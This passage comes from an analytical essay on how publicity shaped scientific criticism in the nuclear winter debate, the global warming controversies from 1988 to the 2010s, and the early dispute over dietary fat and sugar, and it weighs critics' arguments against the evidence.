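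"Nuclear Winter Reappraised" (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) appeared in Foreign Affairs, the policy journal in which Sagan (1983) had used the TTAPS results to argue for cutting nuclear arsenals to a small fraction of their size. The correction therefore reached some of the same readers as the claim, which is unusual.

Turco, Toon and colleagues also took up some of the criticism. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), they reduced their estimates of some fuels, such as construction lumber, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But they also estimated that a given amount of fuel would produce five to six times as much soot as they had first assumed, and that rain would remove less of it. On balance, they expected a summer war to cool northern mid-latitude land by 10 to 20 degrees on average, with local drops of up to 35 degrees. They called the changes in the predicted effects relatively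 minor, while The New York Times headlined its report "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back". Both descriptions are defensible, because the new range is close to the average cooling Turco and colleagues attributed to their 1983 work but much milder than what Parade had printed.

### Seitz's attack and the politics

Most newspaper readers probably knew little of this. In November 1986 the Wall Street Journal published *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz 1986), in which Seitz wrote that the theory had died of a "notorious lack of scientific integrity." Much of the article concerns motives, which have no bearing on how high soot rises. It claims that disarmament activists wanted a new horror, foundations paid for it and an advertising firm sold it.

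Some of Seitz's technical points held up. He mocked the model as a dry, featureless billiard ball, and adding oceans and weather reduced the predicted cooling. He also objected that the Science paper lacked the details needed to check it, and that it cited 136 pages of data only as "in preparation." Specialists had seen a long draft, but an outsider with a copy of Science couldn't have repeated the calculation. He also noticed that Sagan's Foreign Affairs essay quoted a passage about mass extinction that wasn't in the published version of its source, a companion paper in Science.

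Other points were much weaker. Seitz compared the model's assumptions to 40 coin tosses that must all come up heads, and put the odds close to those of a royal flush. The probability of 40 heads in a row is about one in a trillion, while that of a royal flush is about one in 650,000. More importantly, a wrong estimate of one quantity doesn't necessarily make the hypothesis false. For example, TTAPS overestimated the lumber and underestimated the soot, and these errors partly cancelled out.

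Seitz also claimed that more money went to video and advertising than to science in the 1984 fiscal year. The agency's chairman put the cost of the whole campaign at $100,000, while the Pentagon alone spent $1.1 million on the research that year, so the claim could be true only of the organizers' own money.

He also misattributed his best quotation, telling readers that the journal Nature had called the research notorious for its lack of integrity. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on Seitz's blog, correctly credits the words to one climatologist, Kerry Emanuel. Emanuel was a serious critic, but he was not speaking for the journal.

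Still, Seitz recorded a reluctance to criticize that the published literature could not show. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought TTAPS was atrocious science but despaired of correcting the public record, asking, "Who wants to be accused of being in favor of nuclear war?" If other physicists felt the same, the campaign discouraged some of the critics it most needed. It didn't silence Edward Teller, the weapons physicist and promoter of missile defense, who attacked the theory in Nature in 1984 with help from Livermore staff. Yet Teller conceded that a nuclear winter had not been ruled out.

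People disagreed about the policy at least as much as about the physics. Rueter and Kalil found in *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter* that hawks used the theory to argue for new weapons and missile defense, while doves used the same data to argue for arms control or disarmament. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Winter and Twisted Logic* (1985), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter hardly disputed that enough burning targets could freeze the world, but he objected to keeping the peace by threatening to destroy cities. That is a serious argument, but it isn't a criticism of the risk hypothesis.

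### Whether publicity brought the money

Research on nuclear winter had begun before the public heard of it. A panel met at the National Academy of Sciences in April 1982, recognized that smoke might be important, and recommended a full investigation. Congress held hearings that September in response to Crutzen and Birks. The Pentagon spent $400,000 on the question in the 1983 fiscal year, which ended a month before the Parade article.

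The Livermore study is even better evidence, because it shows that technical papers had led a weapons laboratory to take the danger seriously ten weeks before the publicity. According to the National Security Archive's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), the study credited Crutzen and Birks with prompting the work. It estimated that a war of about 5,300 megatons could cool continental land by up to 30 degrees, and found its results in "qualitative accord" with the TTAPS draft.

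Publicity probably made the research effort larger. Pentagon spending rose to $1.1 million in 1984 and $1.5 million in 1985, with $2.5 million planned for 1986, and the Energy Department was spending roughly another $2 million a year. Congress also ordered the defense secretary to review the science. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since the military had good reason to investigate whether even a nuclear war it won might freeze its own country. But Weinberger said he examined TTAPS so closely because its "widespread dissemination" made a detailed review important, which is rare documentary evidence of publicity prompting rigorous criticism.

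Money also paid for measurements. In late 1986 researchers from the Forest Service, NASA and the Defense Department burned 600 acres of forest near Los Angeles and flew aircraft through the smoke to find out how much light it blocked. Probably few doubters could have arranged this on their own.

### Kuwait and the loss of interest

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned in January that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. The smoke darkened the sky over the Persian Gulf and lowered temperatures there by several degrees, but most of it stayed in the lower atmosphere and did not harm Asian harvests. Sagan admitted the mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

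Sagan's forecast for Kuwait could have come true, so its failure suggests that sunlight doesn't always lift thick smoke into the stratosphere. However, scattered wells in a desert are a poor model for a city burning as a single mass, which would be hot enough to carry soot much higher. Turco and colleagues had also noted some evidence that soot from crude oil takes up water more easily than other soot, which would help rain remove it. The Kuwait fires therefore refuted Sagan's forecast but only weakened the argument about burning cities.

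Governments were losing interest by then. Scouras and colleagues mainly blame the end of the Cold War, along with impractical policy proposals, unresolved science and the mixing of science with politics, which gave officials a convenient excuse to ignore the findings. But the end of the Cold War can't explain the whole decline, because by their count publications peaked soon after the TTAPS paper and had dropped to one or two a year by 1987. The few studies from the early 1990s used better models and still found that land would cool by 10 to 20 degrees. After 1994 the research practically stopped for more than a decade, although nobody had refuted the central claim.

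### The revival and the dispute over soot

Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and others revived the subject in 2007 by simulating a much smaller war, between India and Pakistan. In their model, explosions totalling little more than one megaton cooled the world by an average of 1.25 degrees for years and reduced rainfall by 10 percent. A simulated war between the United States and Russia produced 7 to 8 degrees of cooling worldwide. Robock and Toon wrote for Scientific American, but there was no campaign like that of 1983, and Congress held no hearings.

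Rigorous criticism came more slowly after 2007 than in the 1980s. Three-dimensional simulations were appearing within two years of the Parade article, while the sharpest challenge after 2007 took eleven years. This fits the idea that publicity speeds up testing, but a nuclear war between the superpowers also seemed much more likely in 1983, so publicity may not explain the whole difference.

In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, challenged the work of Robock and Toon's group. They used the same India–Pakistan war and climate model with which the group had found cooling of up to 1.6 degrees in 2014, but they simulated the fires in detail instead of assuming that the soot reached a great height. In their simulations, too little soot rose high enough to cause a nuclear winter.

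Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a dense city. They argued that it had too little fuel to become a firestorm, a mass fire that draws in wind from every side and drives smoke upward. In 2020, Livermore researchers ran a third study, in which the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos one, but the cooling did not last as long as Robock and Toon's group had found. Within two years, critics and defenders had narrowed their dispute about the global climate to how much fuel a city contains and how it burns.

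Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains the disagreement mainly by who employs the scientists. University researchers tend to find severe effects, while researchers at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, tend to play them down. Ross is right that the laboratories have a vested interest, and that they and their civilian colleagues could settle some of the assumptions in advance by working together. But Livermore does not fit this account well. Its scientists calculated severe cooling in 1983 and published results in 2020 that went against those of Los Alamos.

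Congress ordered a new review in its defense legislation for 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. It covers wars from small regional exchanges to conflicts between major powers. According to Ross, the committee found broad agreement that a large amount of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet substantially. Studies conflicted on whether that much soot would get there, and the committee largely avoided choosing between them. In December 1984, the National Research Council's committee had started its list of the largest uncertainties with the quantity of smoke and the height it would reach. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

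## Global warming from 1988 to the 2010s

On June 23, 1988, James Hansen, a climate scientist who directed a NASA institute in New York, told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. His testimony the previous November had attracted little attention. He had suggested that a hearing might go better in hot weather, and Washington reached a record temperature on the day of the June hearing. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026), American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987.

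The idea of global warming was much older than the publicity. By the end of the 1970s most specialists expected warming, though they thought it would become evident only around 2000. In *Global Warming*, his 1989 testimony to Congress, Schneider reported that atmospheric scientists considered the greenhouse effect beyond question and were virtually certain that people had caused the 25 percent rise in carbon dioxide since the Industrial Revolution. They disagreed about how much warming would follow, with estimates ranging from 1 to 10°C by the end of the twenty-first century.

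They also disagreed about whether the effect had begun to show. Schneider thought it would take another decade or two to be sure. In its 1990 *Policymakers Summary*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the science, also put unequivocal detection at least a decade away. Hansen therefore went further than his colleagues on detection, but not on the basic physics.

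### The claim and the first replies

Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made two statements that people soon merged. He calculated that natural variation had about a 1 percent chance of producing the observed warming of almost 0.4°C, so he was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He then gave his opinion that the greenhouse effect had been detected. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, because something else, such as a brighter sun, could have caused a real trend. Even Hansen's admirers confuse the two. RealClimate's *The greenhouse effect is here* (2018), a post on a climate scientists' blog, describes him as 99 percent sure that human-caused warming had arrived.

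Hansen also told the senators that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect. But the United States had a severe drought that summer, and many news reports gave the impression that he had blamed it on global warming. Other scientists, who often knew his testimony only from the press, were angry. When Kevin Trenberth and colleagues calculated that unusual temperatures in the Pacific had probably contributed to the drought, newspapers reported this as a defeat for the greenhouse effect. Schneider called the result "an artificial debate." Trenberth's work was sound, but it refuted a claim Hansen hadn't made.

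A better criticism appeared in the same months. Cities are warmer than the countryside, so a thermometer in a growing town can record warming that has nothing to do with the climate. Tom Karl, a government scientist, had access to a large network of rural stations, which he and Phil Jones used to check two temperature records. They found that the record from Hansen's institute exaggerated warming in the United States by about 0.3°C, and a British one by about 0.15°C.

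In the Washington Post, the climatologist Patrick Michaels cited Karl's work and suggested that there might have been no significant global warming for a century. Schneider calculated that even if the American error applied worldwide, Hansen's estimate of warming over the century would fall from 0.8 to 0.5°C, and the British estimate from 0.6 to about 0.45°C. Newspaper readers thus received a bad inference from a correction that was useful to specialists.

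Climate research grew quickly after 1988. Leading journals such as Nature and Science soon went from publishing one or two significant climate articles a year to publishing one almost every week. AIP considers it impossible to judge how much of this growth public interest caused, since better computer models and new data from ancient ice also made the subject more attractive. But scientists seeking money, students or space in a journal could now expect a more favorable response. RealClimate's later check of Hansen's 1988 forecast suggests that the extra research was needed. His middle scenario warmed too fast, partly because it assumed higher levels of greenhouse gases and other heating influences than actually occurred. Correcting for this brings the forecast close to the observed trend, although his model was probably still somewhat too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

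### Satellites that showed little warming

In 1990 Roy Spencer and John Christy published a temperature record based on weather satellite measurements of microwaves given off by oxygen in the air. It showed little or no warming in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, while thermometers on the ground showed about 0.2°C per decade. Climate models predicted that the troposphere would warm too, and in the tropics even faster than the surface, so if the satellite record was right, there was a problem with the models or the thermometers.

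This was disconfirming work, and Spencer and Christy did it seriously. They found several sources of error in the instruments themselves. But other scientists went on to find errors that they had missed or introduced:

- In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel noticed that the satellites were slowly sinking, which changed the angle of view and produced a false cooling. Correcting for this added about 0.12°C per decade to the trend. Spencer and Christy then made further adjustments that largely cancelled the increase.
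- Mears, Schabel and Wentz (2003), in *A Reanalysis of the MSU Channel 2 Tropospheric Temperature Record*, started again from the raw data for a slightly higher layer of air. They found warming of 0.097°C per decade, where Christy and Spencer had found almost none. The difference came mainly from how each team corrected for the temperature of an object that the instrument uses to calibrate itself.
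- In 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that Spencer and Christy had made one of their adjustments in the wrong direction.

The last error was in the correction for satellite drift. A satellite that first passes overhead at two in the afternoon may drift over the years until it passes at six, when the air is cooler. Suppose this makes the air appear to cool by 0.05°C per decade. An analyst who subtracts 0.05 from the trend instead of adding it doubles the error to 0.10°C per decade.

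Spencer and Christy accepted the correction within days and credited Mears and Wentz in a note reproduced in Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005). Their trend rose to 0.12°C per decade, while other groups' estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.24, according to the Swiss Academy of Sciences' summary, *Discrepancies between surface and lower troposphere temperature trends resolved*. But the error had lasted seven years in a famous dataset. RealClimate (2005) dates it to 1998 and points out that Christy had used the faulty data in Senate testimony.

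Christy, Spencer and Mears helped write the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Temperature Trends in the Lower Atmosphere* (2006). This government report concluded that the global discrepancy "no longer exists" and that only the discrepancy in the tropics remained unresolved. It also credited corrections to weather-balloon data, some of which came from instruments heated by the sun. The challenge therefore failed as an objection to global warming but improved two sets of measurements.

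Christy was also an author of a 2007 paper that claimed a significant conflict between models and observations in the tropics. Benjamin Santer and colleagues replied that its statistical test was flawed, as a fact sheet on RealClimate explains. The test compared the observations with the average of many models, and the uncertainty of that average shrinks with more models, so even a good model could fail. Still, in 2021 the IPCC concluded that most models overestimate warming in the tropical troposphere, which supports part of the criticism.

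Skeptics had made the satellite record famous, which led others to check it. Mears and colleagues began their reanalysis because the data had become so important to climate research. Publicity for a criticism can evidently attract scrutiny, much as publicity for a risk hypothesis can.

### The hockey stick

In 1998 and 1999, Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes estimated past temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere from tree rings, ice cores and other natural records. Their graph was nearly flat for most of a thousand years and rose steeply in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick. The IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001.

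Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian with a career in mineral exploration, has said that in 2002 he began to wonder how anybody knew that 1998 had been the warmest year of the millennium, a claim his government was using to promote the Kyoto climate treaty. His account is unusually direct evidence that publicity brought in a critic, since a specialist journal would probably never have reached him.

McIntyre and the economist Ross McKitrick found a fault in how Mann's team had condensed many tree-ring series into a few patterns. The standard technique gives most weight to the series that vary most around their average. Mann's team had measured variation around the 1902–1980 average instead of the average for the whole period. For example, if a series stands at 0 for 500 years and at 1 for the last 80, its squared deviations from its overall average add up to about 69, but its squared deviations from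 the average of the last 80 years add up to 500. This series, which is shaped like a hockey stick, would therefore get about seven times as much weight as it should. In 2005 McIntyre and McKitrick showed that the method could extract hockey sticks even from random series with no climate signal.

Congress asked for an assessment, and the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) partly supported both sides. The committee agreed that the method was biased and advised against it, but judged that the bias had little effect on the final curve, since reconstructions made without the method looked similar. It also agreed that better access to data would increase confidence in such work. Lack of access had been one of McIntyre's main complaints.

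The committee had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years. It found the same claim only "plausible" for the past thousand years, and had even less confidence that the 1990s were the warmest decade and 1998 the warmest year. The claim that had caught McIntyre's attention was therefore among the weakest of the original conclusions.

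The committee also stressed that these reconstructions were not the primary evidence for human-caused warming. Some other evidence doesn't depend on tree rings or weather stations. Surface warming spreads slowly down into rock, so temperatures in deep boreholes preserve a blurred record of it. These temperatures indicate a warming of about 0.7°C between 1850 and 1990, according to the full National Academy of Sciences report. Rock boreholes can't settle the medieval question because their record is too blurred before about 1500.

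Mann's team followed the committee's suggestions in *Proxy-based reconstructions of hemispheric and global surface temperature variations* (2008), using far more data and other statistical methods. They concluded that recent warmth was unusual compared with at least the previous 1,300 years, even when they left out the tree-ring data. McIntyre and McKitrick promptly objected that the team had used data from some Finnish lake sediments upside down. In 2019 an international group, PAGES 2k, applied seven statistical methods to a shared global dataset. All seven put the fastest warming of the past two thousand years in the late twentieth century, so the conclusion didn't depend on the original error.

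### A skeptic checks the thermometers

The physicist Richard Muller had publicly accepted McIntyre and McKitrick's criticism, and he also doubted the thermometer record. Skeptics complained that earlier groups had used only a fraction of the world's weather stations, that many stations were badly placed, and that growing cities had contaminated the data. In 2010 Muller and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth to test these complaints. A foundation run by the industrialist Charles Koch, who also funded opponents of climate regulation, gave it $150,000.

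Muller's team combined data from more than 36,000 stations with a new statistical method. To test for urban heating, they compared the trend from very rural stations with the trend from all stations. They also compared well-placed American stations with badly placed ones. Neither urban heating nor bad placement made much difference. In 2011 they reported that land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, close to what the earlier groups had found.

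Most climate scientists learned little from this, because Karl and others had been checking for urban heating since the 1980s. The project was more valuable as a test that a critic had designed and whose results could have supported him. The blogger Anthony Watts, who had organized a survey of badly placed stations, announced beforehand that he would accept whatever the team found. He then rejected the results, objecting to the period they covered and to their release before peer review.

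In 2012 Muller went further and wrote in the New York Times that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming. He based this on how well a curve calculated from carbon dioxide and volcanic eruptions matched the temperatures. The match is weaker evidence than there is for the warming itself, since other rising quantities could also match well. Judith Curry, who had worked with the team, declined to be an author of the paper reporting this match.

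### Criticism that failed

Few critics did as well as these. From 1989 the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank, published reports in which prominent physicists attributed recent warming to the sun and predicted that the planet would soon cool. The prediction was testable, but it was wrong. According to AIP, the most outspoken critiques tended to appear in conservative media or industry-funded publications rather than in peer-reviewed journals.

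Even the peer-reviewed criticism was often poor. In *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2016), Rasmus Benestad and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 papers that disputed human-caused warming or an important part of the case for it. They found faults in all of them, including unsuitable statistics, physically implausible assumptions and the omission of data that didn't fit. One paper used a model based on natural cycles to explain 4,000 years of Greenland temperatures. The model failed when Benestad's team extended it to earlier data that the paper had left out.

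Benestad and colleagues chose well-known papers instead of a random sample and didn't apply the same procedure to a matching set of mainstream papers, so nobody can tell from their work how much worse the skeptical papers were than ordinary climate science. But these 38 papers had passed peer review and attracted attention, so typical criticism in pamphlets and on television was presumably no better.

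### Would industry have paid for doubt anyway?

In 1989 oil companies, carmakers and other large corporations formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars over the next decade on publicity against action on global warming. O'Donnell's *Of loaded dice and heated arguments* credits Hansen's testimony with setting off an "unprecedented public relations war." The timing is consistent with that explanation, but also with companies responding to the threat of regulation.

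The New York Times' *Losing Earth* (2019) dates the coordinated campaign to the end of 1989, after oil companies had spent years researching the problem in good faith. By then, more than 60 governments had sent delegates to a meeting about a binding treaty. Industries had also responded similarly to warnings about leaded gasoline, acid rain and the ozone layer. In 1998, a few months after governments agreed on the Kyoto treaty, a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute wrote a plan, later leaked, to recruit and train sympathetic scientists.

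*Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) models why companies pay for doubt. A reporter asks a random expert for an opinion and then asks the opposing interest group for a reply. The group can respond only if it has recruited its own expert, which costs more when experts are united against it. Suppose recruitment costs $1 million when experts are divided and $10 million when they agree. A group with $5 million at stake recruits only when experts are divided, so readers can infer from a two-sided story that the question is open. A group with $50 million at stake always recruits, so every story has two sides and readers learn nothing from the coverage.

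In this model, the money depends on the stakes and on how likely experts are to agree. The first IPCC report in 1990 fits this reasonably well, since newspapers hardly covered it but conservative groups' efforts to cast doubt grew rapidly in the following decade. But publicity helped create the stakes. Members of Congress introduced some 32 climate bills in 1988, which they would hardly have done without the hot summer and the headlines. Industry would probably have paid for doubt as soon as a treaty was likely, even without Hansen, but the publicity may have brought this forward by several years.

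### What the public saw

Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004) examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35 percent emphasized the human role but presented both sides. Giving the two views equal attention was false balance by 2002, but that criticism is less fair to articles from 1990, when the IPCC thought unequivocal detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was at least a decade away.

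Coverage seems to have become less accurate as the science became firmer. A study of major US newspapers, described by AIP, found that until 1994 they cited highly respected climate scientists considerably more often than critics linked to conservative think tanks. After 1995, they cited the two groups about equally often. The IPCC had formally concluded at the end of 1995 that humans were probably causing at least part of the warming.

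Some journalists hoped to solve the problem by quoting both sides and also saying where most experts stood. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this with films and economic questions. All participants saw how many experts were on each side. Some also read one comment from each side, and knew how Koehler had selected the comments. They distinguished less clearly than those who saw only the numbers between questions on which experts agreed and questions on which experts were divided, and were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide policy. Few people have political loyalties to films, so the effect can occur without polarization.

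*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with the 386 most-cited climate scientists across about 100,000 media articles, and found that the contrarians appeared in 49 percent more articles. That figure is somewhat misleading, because the researchers took the contrarians from lists of conference speakers, contributors to a rival report and people profiled by a website that tracks climate disinformation. Many were politicians or businesspeople skilled at getting publicity, while the scientists were selected only by how often they were cited.

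| Comparison | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists |
|---|---|---|
| All 386 in each group, all media | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 with research publications in each group, 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

The last row is the fairest comparison, and there the scientists lead by 38 percent. That lead is small given that their work had at least 7.6 times as many citations. An article may mention a contrarian in order to criticize them, so Petersen and colleagues' counts measure visibility but not approval.

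### Polarization among the well informed

After the Kyoto conference in December 1997, American opinion on global warming had barely changed overall, but the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans had widened. In a 2012 paper, *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Dan Kahan and colleagues tested whether people who understand science better are less partisan on the issue. They gave 1,540 American adults questions on basic science and mathematics, asked about their values, and had them rate the risk of climate change.

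People with higher scores were very slightly less concerned overall. Higher scorers were a little more worried if they had egalitarian and communitarian values, but less worried if they had hierarchical and individualist values, so the two groups differed most among the highest scorers. Kahan argues that people use their reasoning skills to reach the conclusions their group expects. He also argues that an issue need not become polarized, which he illustrates elsewhere by comparing two vaccines.

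A survey taken at one time can't establish this cause. People who know more science may also follow politics more closely and have heard more of their own side's arguments. Either way, the result counts against Mill's idea of the disinterested bystander, because the people best able to judge a technical criticism were also the ones whose judgments differed most by group. But the survey measured how worried people were, not how well they criticized, and a partisan can still find a real mistake.

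### Pressure on scientists and the case against some dissent

In 1996 critics accused Santer, a lead author of the IPCC's second report, of dishonestly altering its conclusions. He spent much of the summer answering the charge, received death threats and considered leaving science. Such attacks could make other scientists more timid. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama," and that their projections had been too mild more often than too severe. In 2007, for example, the IPCC left a possible acceleration of ice flow out of its numerical range for sea-level rise because the science was too uncertain.

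Brysse's team attributes this understatement mainly to scientific norms of restraint that predate any attacks on scientists. Counterexamples include Hansen's 1988 model, which was too sensitive to greenhouse gases, and many later models, which overestimate warming in the tropical troposphere. The evidence that scientists were cautious on some subjects is stronger than the evidence that they had a general habit of understatement.

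*Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, argued that contrarian ideas had also influenced scientists' research. Surface warming seemed to slow after 1998, and contrarians called this a "pause." Scientists began writing papers about the pause, although Lewandowsky's team considered it an ordinary fluctuation. The team suggested that scientists were afraid of looking alarmist and overestimated how many people shared the contrarian view. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues, who included Mann and Santer, replied that the slowdown was real and that studying it had improved understanding of natural variation. If they were right, some of the research that Lewandowsky's team attributed to contrarian influence was a normal response to a reasonable scientific question.

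Biddle and Leuschner drew a stronger conclusion from the climate case. They argued that some dissent harms knowledge itself, because scientists waste time answering bad objections and may avoid controversial topics or soften their claims. Besides the conditions about research standards and the public's interests, their criteria for identifying such dissent were that wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences, and that the error would mostly hurt people other than those who profit from it.

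Answering criticism can take up many scientists' time, as it did in 2025 after the US Department of Energy published a report by a working group that included Christy. According to E&E News' *DOE reframes climate consensus as a debate*, the group also included Spencer, McKitrick and Curry, and wrote the 141-page report in less than two months to support repealing the legal basis for US greenhouse gas rules. Michigan Public (2025) reported that more than 85 scientists produced a review within the 30-day comment period. In *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, the review's editors, Dessler and Kopp (2025), compared the report's methods to those of the tobacco industry.

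Intemann and de Melo-Martín reply that nobody can reliably identify harmful dissent, and that trying to discourage it may silence good critics and make the public more suspicious. The climate case gives them some support. In the 1990s, people trying to discourage harmful dissent would have been tempted to target Spencer and Christy's satellite record. It was wrong and politically convenient for polluters, and Christy presented it to the Senate. Yet it met ordinary scientific standards, and the effort to answer it produced better measurements. The Marshall Institute's reports are a more plausible example of harmful dissent, but anyone who wanted to discourage them would have had to distinguish them from the satellite record before anybody had found its errors.

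## Dietary fat and carbohydrate

The popular claim that saturated fat causes heart disease became official American advice within a few decades. Another popular claim holds that carbohydrate causes obesity by raising insulin, a hormone that makes the body store fat. This claim remained outside the mainstream, and its advocates raised money to test it. Researchers have tested both claims in randomized trials.

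### Six countries, then twenty-two

Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, introduced the fat hypothesis in 1953. He argued that fatty food raises blood cholesterol, which clogs the arteries of the heart. Much of the later dispute concerns one graph in his paper, which showed that deaths from heart disease rose steeply with fat consumption across six countries, from Japan at the bottom to the United States at the top.

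In July 1957 the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and New York State's health commissioner, Herman Hilleboe, plotted 22 countries instead, and the correlation was much weaker. They also found that deaths correlated more strongly with animal protein than with fat. Perhaps fat and protein intake were both signs of wealth, or of how doctors in richer countries filled in death certificates. Keys replied that his critics had counted every form of heart disease, including rheumatic disease, which he didn't attribute to diet. The link with fat remained statistically significant after the other countries were added, according to a blog post, *That Seven Countries White Paper and Ancel Keys' Six Country Plot* (2017), although some accounts say it vanished.

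This rigorous criticism appeared two years before Keys had a bestseller. Keys was a good critic too. In 1955 George Mann, a nutrition researcher at Harvard, fed two men nothing but dried meat, berries and lard for 15 days and reported no significant rise in cholesterol. Keys pointed out that Mann had averaged the two men's results when he should have compared each man with himself. Mann accepted the statistical point but not Keys's conclusion. None of this criticism needed a public campaign, although President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955 had made many Americans worry about heart disease.

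### Whether Keys chose countries to fit

Keys's opponents now mostly accuse him of picking six countries that suited his hypothesis. There are 74,613 ways to choose six countries from 22, so someone free to choose could probably find a neat curve in very untidy data. But Keys wrote that he had found "fully comparable" figures for only six, and the dates support him to some extent. His figures came from 1948 and 1949. Yerushalmy and Hilleboe used deaths from 1951 to 1953 and food statistics that ran to 1954. Some of these figures did not exist when Keys presented his graph in January 1953, so he could not have left them out to improve his result.

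The blog post that makes this argument also insults one of Keys's critics at length, but anyone can check the dates. The dates don't prove that Keys had no usable figures for a seventh country. However, the post notes that Yerushalmy and Hilleboe produced no additional figures for 1948 and 1949, and it quotes the writer Denise Minger on why many countries were unsuitable. For example, France, Chile and Mexico had recorded many coronary deaths under other headings, and the war had disrupted diets in much of Europe.

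Many critics also confuse the graph with the Seven Countries Study, a much larger project that Keys began later. His team examined more than 12,000 middle-aged men, recorded what samples of them ate, and followed them to see who developed heart disease. Harcombe, who also criticizes Keys, treats this confusion in *The Seven Countries Study* as a test of whether people know the subject. She still thinks he selected countries with the answer in mind, because he knew from the graph where to look and recruited colleagues who shared his interests.

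The organizers' explanations partly support her. They chose some areas because friends there offered cheap help, and American railroad workers because the industry kept good records. But they chose eastern Finland for its reputedly high rate of heart disease, according to the Seven Countries Study's *Countries and cohorts*. Including places with extreme rates is a sensible way to look for a cause, but it tends to exaggerate a correlation because it leaves out places with middling rates, where other causes would blur the pattern.

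Harcombe's best objection comes from the study's own results. Men on Corfu and Crete got nearly the same share of their calories from saturated fat, 7 and 8 percent, but coronary death rates were more than five times as high on Corfu. This casts doubt on the idea that saturated fat explains most of the differences. However, only 158 men in the study died of coronary disease in the first five years, or about nine per area, so a few deaths could greatly change the ratio.

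The 1957 criticism probably didn't prompt the bigger study, since an overview from the University of Minnesota dates the first pilot surveys to 1956. Yerushalmy and Hilleboe had warned that a correlation was weak evidence of a cause, and that people would repeat it until it looked like proof. When popular writers rediscovered their criticism half a century later, many made it worse by turning it into a claim that Keys had hidden data from 16 countries.

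### Yudkin and sugar

John Yudkin, a nutritionist in London, thought sugar was a more likely cause of heart disease than fat, and argued this to the public in *Pure, White and Deadly* (1972). Keys had attacked the idea in print the year before. In the Seven Countries Study, areas where people ate more sugar did have more heart disease, but Keys attributed this to saturated fat, which people in those areas also ate more of.

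Harcombe gives the correlation between sugar and saturated fat in the study as 0.84. Squaring this gives 0.71, so differences in saturated fat intake accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in sugar intake between areas. Only the remaining 29 percent, spread over fewer than 20 areas, could help separate their effects. Yudkin could have answered, with about as much justification, that sugar explained the correlation between saturated fat and heart disease.

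A 1999 reanalysis found that coronary deaths had a correlation of 0.821 with sweets, which included pastries, and 0.798 with animal foods. A 2016 article in The Guardian presented this as showing that sugar was more strongly correlated with coronary deaths than saturated fat was. The difference is far too small to show that, and neither category isolates sugar or saturated fat, since pastries contain fat and the animal foods included eggs and margarine.

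Yudkin's hypothesis did badly among specialists, partly for good reasons. He had reported that heart patients ate much more sugar than other people, but Britain's Medical Research Council found little support for this in 1970. But in 2016, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco showed from archives that a sugar industry group had paid Harvard scientists for a 1967 review that played down sugar and blamed fat. The review did not disclose the payment. Yudkin's evidence was still weak, but less of the criticism was independent than his contemporaries thought.

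### Advice before the trials

In 1957 an American Heart Association committee saw no case for drastic changes to the public's diet. Two years later, Keys and his wife Margaret published *Eat Well and Stay Well*, a cookbook that explained the hypothesis and sold over 75,000 copies in four months. In January 1961 *Time* put Keys on its cover. By the end of that year, a new Heart Association committee, which included Keys and two former skeptics, had advised people at high risk to replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the main kind in corn and soybean oil. In 1965 the association extended this advice to everyone.

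Leng (2018) points out in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* that no randomized trial had yet tested such a diet in people who already had heart disease. Four such trials were published between 1965 and 1968, so official endorsement evidently hadn't prevented them. One, in Oslo, found fewer repeat heart attacks but no significant reduction in total deaths, and its author considered the results favorable to the diet. The investigators in the other three thought their results counted against it.

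It may have affected who heard about the trials. Leng examined 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed them. Twenty-eight judged that the trials supported the diet, and 23 of those cited only the Oslo trial. This looks like bias, but some of the reviewers may not have known about the other trials, and anyone who had read only the Oslo trial would naturally favor the diet.

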